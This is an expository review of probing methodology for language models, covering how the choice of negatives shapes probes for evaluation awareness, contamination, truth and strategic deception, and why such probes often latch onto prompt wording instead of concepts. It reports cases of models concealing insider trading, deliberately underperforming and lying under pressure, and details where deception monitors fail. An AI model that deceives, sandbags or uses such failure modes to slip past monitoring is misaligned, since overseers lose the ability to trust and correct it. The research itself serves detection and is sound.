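Probes for evaluation awareness, which test whether a model registers that someone is testing it, often use much less closely matched examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, for example, tests how well its probes distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUC is above 0.7 for all six models. But benchmark questions and chat messages also differ in format, length and tone, any of which could contribute to those scores.

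Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context with a two-by-two design. Each prompt came either from an evaluation or from ordinary use (deployment), and was either in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, or in free form:

- *Evaluation, benchmark format:* questions from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic.
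- *Evaluation, free form:* the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.
- *Deployment, free form:* users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats.
- *Deployment, benchmark format:* ShareGPT messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, without mentioning a test.

The benchmark questions were longer than the chat messages, with medians of 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova therefore sampled chat messages to match the benchmark questions' length distribution, which left 1,076 prompts in each group.

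The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and free-form chat messages, the contrast earlier work typically used. The paired probe was trained on all four groups. Both were linear probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe labelled "evaluation" at one layer.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | Chat messages | Chat messages in benchmark format |
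|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten chat messages as evaluation, and the figure was almost the same at the other layers. Tone did not explain this, because the probe labelled almost none of the messages as evaluation when they were rewritten to sound academic but left in free form.

Rewriting introduced a new cue, because the language model had filled in answers in some of the messages. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the messages as evaluation. The answers partly hid the effect of format, but a similar artefact in another study could just as easily create a false effect.

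The 94.5% is good evidence that the standard probe relies on format. The probe may not have been mistaken every time, though, because a message rewritten as a four-option question may really look like a test, in which case the supposed negative satisfies the rule.

Devbunova takes the paired probe's 7.2% as a sign that it learned the underlying concept. This is harder to accept because each of the four groups came from a different source or process, and the test prompts came from the same four groups as the training prompts. With thousands of activation values per prompt, a linear probe that can distinguish four groups can usually sort them into two classes however they are labelled. The probe may have learned to recognise MuTual rather than evaluation. The opening line of a dialogue gives little indication that someone is testing the model, and Devbunova describes these lines as only an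 approximation of evaluation prompts, yet the probe labelled all of them correctly. Their length may have helped, since they were shorter than the other prompts.

Testing the paired probe on sources absent from its training data would help settle this. Devbunova did try both probes on two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe labelled any of the prompts as evaluation. Real users could send the same requests, so this doesn't prove that the paired probe failed, but it gives no sign that the probe recognises evaluations in general.

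Crossing a cue with balance also requires all four combinations to exist. No balanced string has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so researchers can give every string equal numbers of each but can't cross that cue with balance. They can cross balance with the second bracket, which is opening in 9 of the 14 balanced strings and closing in the other 5.

### Using the same material in both classes

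When the rule concerns how two things fit together, the same material can appear in both the positives and the negatives. Recognising where the material came from then doesn't help tell positives from negatives.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) examines whether the activations of a model that answers questions about videos indicate that the video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer the question. The positives were stretches of video that contained the evidence, and the negatives were stretches that didn't.

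A baseline that used only the elapsed time got an AUC of 0.950 when all the negatives came from before the evidence appeared, but only 0.527 when they came from both before and after. With these better negatives, probes on seven models still scored between 0.733 and 0.905.

For a stricter test, Ben-Ami and colleagues took two questions, A and B, about the same video, and two stretches of it. Stretch 1 contained the evidence for A only, and stretch 2 contained the evidence for B only. This gives four combinations:

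| | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | positive | negative |
| Question B | negative | positive |

Each stretch and each question appears once as a positive and once as a negative. A probe that looks only at the video therefore gets an AUC of exactly 0.5, whether it uses elapsed time, brightness, movement or something that nobody has considered. If s is the probe's score, the effect of interest is

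[s(A, 1) − s(B, 1)] − [s(A, 2) − s(B, 2)].

The effect is zero for any probe that only adds a score for the question to a score for the video. Across 1,208 sets of four, the effect was clearly positive, and the AUC was 0.727. That AUC is lower than many published probe scores, but far fewer cues can explain it.

The same design would suit a rule about whether an answer follows an instruction, with two instructions and two answers that each follow only one of them. It also works for the halves of bracket strings, though with a complication. `(((())))` and `()()()()` are both balanced, but swapping their last four brackets gives `((((()()` and `()()))))`, which are both unbalanced. Each half now appears once in each class, so a probe that has memorised which beginnings tend to be balanced gets only 50% accuracy.

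A counting probe, however, gets 100%, and choosing different halves would not prevent this. If two balanced strings have the same number of brackets open at the halfway point, swapping their second halves produces two more balanced strings. If the numbers differ, the new strings have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Crossing the halves rules out any explanation that depends on one half alone, but not counting, which depends on both.

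### What a classifier can do without the network

When positives and negatives can't be closely matched, researchers can at least measure how easily surface features distinguish them. They train a classifier on those features alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's. Wang and colleagues used a word-based classifier as this kind of baseline for malicious prompts.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, applies this idea to benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included the questions used to test it. A probe for contamination tries to separate text that the model may have seen from text that it hasn't. Braun's surface classifier uses four groups of features:

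- the average of the model's word vectors, before any layer has processed them;
- short sequences of characters;
- simple statistics, such as length and the share of punctuation;
- how predictable the text is to an unrelated language model.

None of these features should reveal what the model under test remembers, yet the surface classifier reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86 on WikiMIA, a standard dataset for this problem. WikiMIA's two sets contain Wikipedia passages from before and after a model's training cutoff, so they differ in topic and vocabulary. The classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, about the same as guessing, on the Pile, a large text collection whose training and validation passages are more alike. Under Braun's procedure, a probe's result on WikiMIA is inconclusive, however well the probe does, because the two sets are too easy to tell apart.

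Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and treating any remainder as evidence of memory can produce many false alarms. Braun simulated data with no contamination and used a test based on the largest remainder across layers. The test gave a false alarm in 3% of trials with 96 surface features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. Adding features made the surface classifier less accurate, because it had more to estimate from the same number of examples, so the probe looked better by comparison. A researcher who adds features to be cautious could therefore make a false alarm more likely.

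Braun's alternative compares how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, so that any constant baseline cancels out. But surface differences can also be easier to read at some layers than at others. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen texts into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the original sets do, then subtracts the layer-by-layer pattern for those groups.

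The correction worked in simulations but was noisy on real models. In a test on a model whose training data included a random subset of a benchmark, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. When Braun included this uncertainty, the p-value of the one result that had looked significant rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. None of the valid tests detected contamination, even when the training data repeated the benchmark questions 50 times.

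For now, a surface classifier seems more useful for checking the examples than for correcting the probe's score. If the classifier does much better than chance, the negatives need more work. If it does no better than chance, a high probe score is more informative, provided the classifier had enough data to find the obvious differences.

### Keeping pairs together

Splitting paired data at random into training and test sets can push a probe's test accuracy below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what a language model remembers. Each example had two versions, one with such a conflict and one without. When Yen split the individual versions at random, test accuracy at one layer was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy was 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept in the same set.

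The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe may wrongly give the test version its partner's label. In the extreme case, a probe copies the label of the most similar training item. If 80% of the items are in the training set, about 80% of test items have their partner there, and the probe gets all of these wrong. It gets about half of the rest right by chance, for an overall accuracy of about 10%.

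Near-copies with the same label have the opposite effect, inflating a probe's score when they are split between the training and test data. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports AUCs close to 1.0 even in a control that should have been uninformative, because nearly identical activations were in both sets. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), several training rows came from each source item, and splitting them at random had inflated earlier results.

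Both effects appear in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), which examines a widely used archive of time series, such as sensor readings. In a traffic dataset, a classifier's accuracy was 100% on test series that also occurred in the training set and 68.1% on the others. In the Strawberry dataset, where some repeated series had conflicting labels, its accuracy was 0% on the repeated series and 98.6% on the rest.

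Below-chance accuracy can arise without any duplicates. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), which concerns brain imaging, traces it to a more general mistake, in which researchers balance the full dataset but ignore that balance when they split it. Suppose there are 10 positives and 10 negatives, and a researcher repeatedly trains on 19 and tests on the one left out. The left-out item's class is always the minority in the training set, so a classifier that always predicts the more common class is wrong every time.

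The remedy is to assign whole pairs, or whole sets of four, to either training or testing, as Ben-Ami and colleagues did. Estimates of uncertainty should also keep related items together. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* computes its confidence intervals by resampling questions rather than individual answers, since answers to the same question are not independent.

Even with a correct split, a high score on matched examples may be unremarkable. Yen applied the probes to a task in which a language model broke biographies into separate claims. Yen had altered a year in each biography, and the model was instructed to correct mistakes. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. At the last layer, a probe separated these groups with an AUC of 0.98. But 95% of random directions at that layer had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so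 even a random direction could score highly.

Yen suspects that a few high-variance directions in the activations can separate small, structured sets like these, but did not test this. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer beat the random directions, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them. Testing random directions takes little compute, and the comparison seems most important for small matched datasets.

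### Cues that nobody has thought of

Researchers can match examples only on cues they have thought of, and matching on one cue can strengthen another. For example, restricting the negatives to the 56 unbalanced strings with equal numbers of each bracket slightly helped a probe that looks only at the first bracket. A researcher could remove the cues in the first and last brackets by keeping only negatives that begin with an opening bracket and end with a closing one, as every balanced string does, but only six of the 56 qualify.

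The first and last brackets no longer help a probe, but the second now helps more. A probe that labels a string balanced if its second bracket is an opening one correctly classifies 9 of the 14 positives and 5 of the 6 remaining negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 74%. With all 56 original negatives, its balanced accuracy was 59%.

Braun acknowledges that surface classifiers have the same limit. When a probe beats one, the comparison covers only the features that the researcher chose to include, so Braun recommends publishing the list of features for others to extend.

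Random assignment is the usual way to deal with unknown cues. If researchers choose at random which benchmark questions go into a model's training data, the included and excluded questions can differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has considered. This works for contamination because nothing in a question's text determines whether the model has seen it. Random assignment isn't possible for a rule about the text itself, such as whether parentheses are balanced, because the text of a string like `())(()()` determines whether it follows the rule.

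A partial substitute is to make negatives in several unrelated ways, then train the probe on one set and test it on the others, as Li and Kim did with different grammatical errors. A cue introduced by one method is less likely to help the probe with negatives made by another. Cues from the positives are harder to remove, because every set of negatives may lack them.

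## Does the choice of negatives decide which concept the probe finds?

The 14 balanced strings satisfy both the balance rule and the rule of equal numbers, so only the negatives determine which rule a probe has to learn. The same applies to concepts that are harder to define, such as honesty, where the probe's target isn't fixed until a researcher chooses the dishonest examples.

Suppose the positives are correct answers a language model gives when it has no reason to lie. The negatives could be lies it tells on instruction, mistakes, or false statements it makes while playing a character.

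| Example | Is the answer true? | Does the model have the correct answer available? | Does the prompt ask for deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (positive) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie on instruction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake | No | Often not | No |
| False statement in character | No | Yes | No |

A probe trained with instructed lies as negatives can succeed by detecting the instruction. If the negatives are mistakes, it can detect uncertainty instead, and if they are role-play, it can detect the character. All three might be called honesty probes and might score well on their own held-out data.

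People have already mistaken models' errors for lies when a probe gave the right answer and the model's output was wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that in many cases where the two disagreed, the probe did better because it was better calibrated on answers the model was uncertain about.

Researchers also disagree about role-play. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a falsehood told in character as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same false content either way. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, expect AI companies to want probes that don't flag harmless role-play. The two groups would have to label some of the same examples in opposite ways.

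### Finding truth without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows that people don't. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid them with a method called contrast-consistent search, which turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". One of the two must be true, but the method doesn't use labels for which one it is.

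After removing the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, the researchers train a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true. They minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence term penalises that. The total is zero only if one text in the pair gets 1 and the other gets 0. The probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

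A perfect probe would still have zero loss if all its answers were reversed. Burns and colleagues therefore scored both versions on the test data and reported the higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also remained accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the calibrated answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to satisfy the loss.

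### How an irrelevant word satisfies the same loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the training objective of contrast-consistent search. In one experiment, the questions asked whether a film review was positive, and the researchers added a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in each pair.

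Let h be 0 for "Banana" and 1 for "Shed". A probe that detected only which word was present would do badly, because both texts in a pair contain the same word. It would give p(x⁺) = p(x⁻) = h, so the consistency term would be (2h − 1)² = 1.

But the probe can combine the word with the answer. Let n be 0 if the text gives the answer "positive" and 1 if it gives "negative", and let p = h ⊕ n. Here ⊕ is "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise.

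| Added word | p(x⁺) = h ⊕ 0 | p(x⁻) = h ⊕ 1 | Consistency term | Confidence term | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (h = 0) | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | 0, "negative" |
| Shed (h = 1) | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | 1, "positive" |

The loss is zero, yet the probe calls every review with "Shed" positive and every review with "Banana" negative, whatever the reviewer thought.

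The intended solution has the same form. If s is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, the text is true when s ⊕ n = 1. The loss is therefore no lower for a probe that tracks the review than for one that tracks the word. Removing the average difference between the two answers doesn't help. Since the two words are equally common, h ⊕ n averages ½ both among the texts that say "positive" and among those that say "negative", which leaves no difference to subtract.

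Suppose the question is whether a string of brackets is balanced. There are 2²⁵⁶ ways to assign yes or no to the 256 strings, and all of them can have zero loss. With the badly chosen negatives, which had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, only 2⁵⁶ rules were still possible because those negatives were labelled.

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express all these solutions or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on the language model Chinchilla-70B. Once the random words were present, contrast-consistent search and two other methods that don't use labels did no better than chance at judging the reviews. Many of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

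Probes can also pick up more realistic distractions. When the researchers added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then misclassified new texts about companies, as Alice would have, but still did well on other topics.

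Farquhar and colleagues caution that even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what these probes found, because the probes might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, presumably because the labels were unrelated to the random words or to Alice.

### What happened when researchers added "not"

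Even with labels, a probe may learn another property instead of truth if the two have the same value throughout the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann found this problem in Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes, which failed on negated versions of the statements, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier probes failed in this way even when their training data included negated statements.

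If all the training claims have the same form as "`(()()())` is balanced", a probe can't distinguish "the claim is true" from "the string is balanced", because the two always agree. They always disagree for claims of the form "this string is not balanced", so a probe that reads whether the string is balanced would get every affirmative claim right and every negated claim wrong.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed that models represent truth in two dimensions. In a simplified version, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let r be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

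t·g + t·r·k,

where g is a general truth direction and k is a direction that reverses when the statement contains "not". Between true and false affirmative statements, the average difference is 2(g + k). Between true and false negated statements, it is 2(g − k). How well a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements separates negated ones depends on

(g + k)·(g − k) = ‖g‖² − ‖k‖².

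If k is longer than g, the result is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels k and leaves g. This is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), where training on statements together with their opposites improved performance on other datasets.

Marks and Tegmark also considered whether truth probes merely detect likely text. They trained probes to predict how likely a text was, and these probes separated true from false statements well on some datasets, including Spanish-to-English translations, where truth and likelihood were closely correlated (r = 0.95). On datasets where true statements tended to be less likely, the same probes did worse than chance.

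Bao and colleagues later hypothesised, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), that the failure on negation depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that Bao's group found probes generalised well across simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to general question-answering datasets.

Poulis and colleagues found that the concept a probe finds also depends on the layer. They trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always scored false ones above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

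The share of truth-related variation that each of the two directions explains changes along with this. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the other. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of how models represent truth.

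Handling negation did not make the probes work on every kind of claim either. A probe trained on counting claims about two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. Claims about two cities don't require real counting, since the model can check each city separately.

### Deception probes and their honest examples

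A false statement isn't always deceptive, so probes for deception need a different contrast. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used one in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, the researchers insert the same simple fact after two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. A linear probe then learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the fact. The researchers exclude the last five tokens of the fact so that the probe can't rely on how the statement ends.

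The honest examples control strictly for content, because both classes contain the same facts in the same words, but not for the instruction, which is the only difference between the classes. The training data also contains no lies that the model produced without being instructed to lie.

The probe nevertheless had AUCs above 0.96 in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. It also flagged some completely honest responses, and later studies found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. The honest training examples included neither fiction nor role-play, so training did not penalize the probe for classifying them as deception.

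A separate set of honest responses can show how high a probe scores on ordinary text. Natarajan and colleagues use Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and subtract each probe's median score on it. This makes different probes' scores easier to compare, but it can't show that a probe tends to flag fiction unless the control set contains enough fiction.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. They then measured how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

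| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They take this as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the small share for the training facts is less surprising given that every fact appears in both classes. Replacing the facts leaves the contrast between the classes unchanged, while replacing the prompts gives the probe a different contrast to learn. The result therefore shows that the contrast matters, but not that it captures intention.

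Natarajan and colleagues also wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Over ten test datasets, the standard prompts gave an average AUC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on validation data gave 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the best type for each dataset.

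When each dataset was split in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so the choice of probe was not just luck.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Probes for evaluation awareness involve a similar free choice, because a test can be announced in many ways and contrasted with many kinds of ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and combined them into 36 pairs. Within each pair, the task after the announcement was identical, character for character.

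Noël built a direction from each pair and measured how well it separated 400 test prompts taken from an existing dataset. The score was the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Earlier studies had used this score to check whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two of them had found opposite trends.

In Noël's design, scores rose with model size for some contrasts and fell for others. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and log model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. One announcement told the model that an oversight team was monitoring a trial. Larger models scored higher when Noël contrasted this announcement with a prompt about an agent partway through a job (+0.94), but lower when he contrasted it with a prompt about a private chat (−0.82).

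A correlation across four models could easily be noise, but when Noël split the test prompts in half, the 36 trends in one half agreed well with those in the other (a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples). The trends also ranged from negative to positive in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

The directions depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. Two directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means that they point the same way, so a single task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly. Directions from different pairs of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

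Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. More test items would barely improve reliability, because different prompts rank the models differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual design with one pair of prompts had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this to 0.021, and unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. These exact values come from only four models, and the effect sizes differed in the other two families.

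### Different concepts or artefacts of the wording?

These results have two possible explanations. The probes may find different real concepts, since being monitored in a trial differs from being graded on a benchmark, and bluffing differs from concealment. Or they may find traces of the particular prompts that happen to help on some test sets but not others.

Truth probes provide some evidence of this for real concepts. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they found without a question. Directions found with differently worded questions about truth were closely aligned with one another. In these experiments, asking the model to judge the statement changed the direction much more than rewording the question did.

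Noël's controls suggest artefacts, at least in the published scores on evaluation awareness. Noël ran a shuffled-label control on the contrast from an earlier study, randomly swapping which item in each pair counted as positive. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The test prompts are also easy to separate by their words alone, with an AUC of 0.993. Noël concludes only that these scores can't establish that models represent being tested, not that models fail to represent it.

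The reliability checks can't distinguish a concept from a trace of a prompt, because either would make results agree between two halves of the data. Natarajan and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset for each of their 16 deception types. The probe for the matching type ranked among the best three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. But they created these datasets by prompting the model either to engage in the deception or not to, so a probe that detects such instructions could do well without detecting deception.

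Separating the explanations requires negatives that include truthful answers under the same prompt as the lies. A probe that detects only the prompt will score both alike. Von Klinski and colleagues built a version of this negative class. They prompted three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected their false answers. They also collected correct answers from the same models as ordinary assistants. In the decisive test, they placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt.

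They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. The model had to give a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positives.

| Contrast in the probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
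|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be truthful or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, with and without "not" | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
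| As above, plus answers under an instruction to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The top row shows the probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' contrast between instructions. Its AUC falls from 0.862 to slightly below chance when both answers follow the same prompt, as expected if the probe mainly detects the instruction. The AUC hardly changes for probes whose training data already included true and false answers under the same kind of prompt.

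Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the bottom row. Its additional training examples tell the model to answer incorrectly, and they include both wrong answers, which follow the instruction, and right answers, which don't. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 with the characters' prompts is more impressive because its training data contained no characters.

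Obedience can't explain all the failures, though. Two of the older probes failed the obedience test badly and still did well when both answers followed the character's prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and on tests for two other cues, but its AUC with the characters' prompts was 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect there are other cues they haven't identified.

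Their test also can't rule out that the probe in the top row detects an intention to deceive. The researchers inserted the true answers after the character's prompt, so the model didn't choose them, and its intention may have been the same in both cases. Testing for intention requires truthful answers that a model produces itself under a prompt that encourages lying.

The closest existing test is probably MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie and records whether they do. On its questions about known facts, the probe built from the standard honest and deceptive prompts had an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one example, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when a role calls for a lie.

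A probe built from prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same questions. Both the lies and the truthful answers came from prompts that applied pressure, so detecting pressure alone should not have been enough to tell them apart. This is modest evidence that at least some changes of prompt lead the probe to a different and more relevant concept.

For evaluation awareness, the equivalent negatives would be prompts that contain the words of a test announcement when no test is under way, such as a request to proofread an oversight team's notice. The researchers would also have to keep some announcements out of the training data so that the probe could not pass by memorising their wording.

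## What happens when the negatives already satisfy the rule?

A request to proofread an oversight team's notice is a good negative for an evaluation-awareness probe only if the model doesn't represent the request itself as a test. If it does, the example is actually a positive, and a probe that correctly gives it a high score will be counted as making an error.

A leaky negative is an item labelled negative that satisfies the rule or already triggers the behaviour the probe should detect. The leak rate, a, is the share of nominal negatives (all items labelled negative) that are leaky.

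### Where leaky negatives come from

The simplest way for negatives to satisfy the rule is by chance. If the rule is that brackets must balance, and a researcher uses random strings of eight brackets as negatives, about 5.5% of them (14 in 256) will be balanced.

Shuffling the brackets of a balanced string gives harder negatives because it keeps the numbers of opening and closing brackets equal. But shuffling eight brackets has only 70 possible results, 14 of which are balanced, so the leak rate rises to 20%. A shuffled string of 2n brackets is balanced with probability 1/(n + 1). For forty brackets that is 4.8%, compared with 0.6% for random strings.

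Smaller edits can have even higher leak rates. The table gives the leak rate for several ways of making negatives, and the balanced accuracy a probe would get on the nominal labels if it detected the rule perfectly.

| How the researcher makes a negative | Leak rate | Balanced accuracy of a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a random string | 5.5% | 97.3% |
| Shuffle a balanced string | 20.0% | 90.0% |
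| Exchange the two halves of a balanced string | 28.6% | 85.7% |
| Swap a random opening bracket with a random closing one | 42.0% | 79.0% |
| Swap any two brackets at random | 66.8% | 66.6% |

Reversing a single bracket in a balanced string always breaks the rule, but it also makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets unequal, so a probe that only counts brackets would still classify every example correctly. The more closely a negative resembles a positive, the more likely it is to still satisfy the rule. In prose, too, changing one sentence of a fact-checked answer may leave all the checking in place.

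Randomly sampled negatives can include positives in real data too. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes a search for proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. The positives were 2,453 records from that database, and another 4,906 records were drawn at random from a general protein database. Domain knowledge suggested that about 10% of the 4,906 were also positives. Manual work identified 348, or 7%.

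Researchers often make negatives by prompting a language model to break the rule, for example by telling it to answer carelessly. The model may answer carefully anyway. If the researchers label the activations by the prompt, those activations count as negative even though the model followed the rule.

### Telling a model not to do something

The prompts "mention knives" and "do not mention knives" both contain the word "knives", even though they look like a minimal pair. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested how much of a forbidden concept remains in the activations. For 17 concept categories, they trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish prompts that evoke the concept from matched prompts that leave it out. They then applied the probes to prompts that told the model to avoid the concept, excluding cases where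 the model mentioned it anyway.

With activations averaged over all tokens, the probe's output at layer 1 was 0.632 higher for forbidden concepts than for absent ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this difference is expected, since the average includes the tokens of the forbidden word itself. With only the last token's activations, the largest difference was 0.278, at layer 3, and the difference shrank in later layers. The probes also gave higher outputs, by up to 0.529, when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it, although such a description also contains words related to the concept.

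A researcher who used such prompts as negatives would therefore subtract much of the concept. The difference of means would mostly reflect the contrast between asking for something and forbidding it. A better negative forbids something unrelated, such as umbrellas, which keeps the form of the instruction but removes the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati used this kind of control when they analysed the model's attention.

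The forbidden word can also turn up in the output. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The word appeared in 5% of answers when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8. Negatives made this way are therefore most likely to contain the forbidden word when the model was already likely to produce it.

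The instruction made the word more likely in 27.2% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the instruction and in 12.8% of the others. Naming a word can evidently prompt the model to use it, but in most failures the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it.

Rana also tested another supposed sign of prompting, that the model attends more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". The model did this in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this doesn't explain the failures. An earlier version of the study had not measured how often its signs of failure also occurred in successes.

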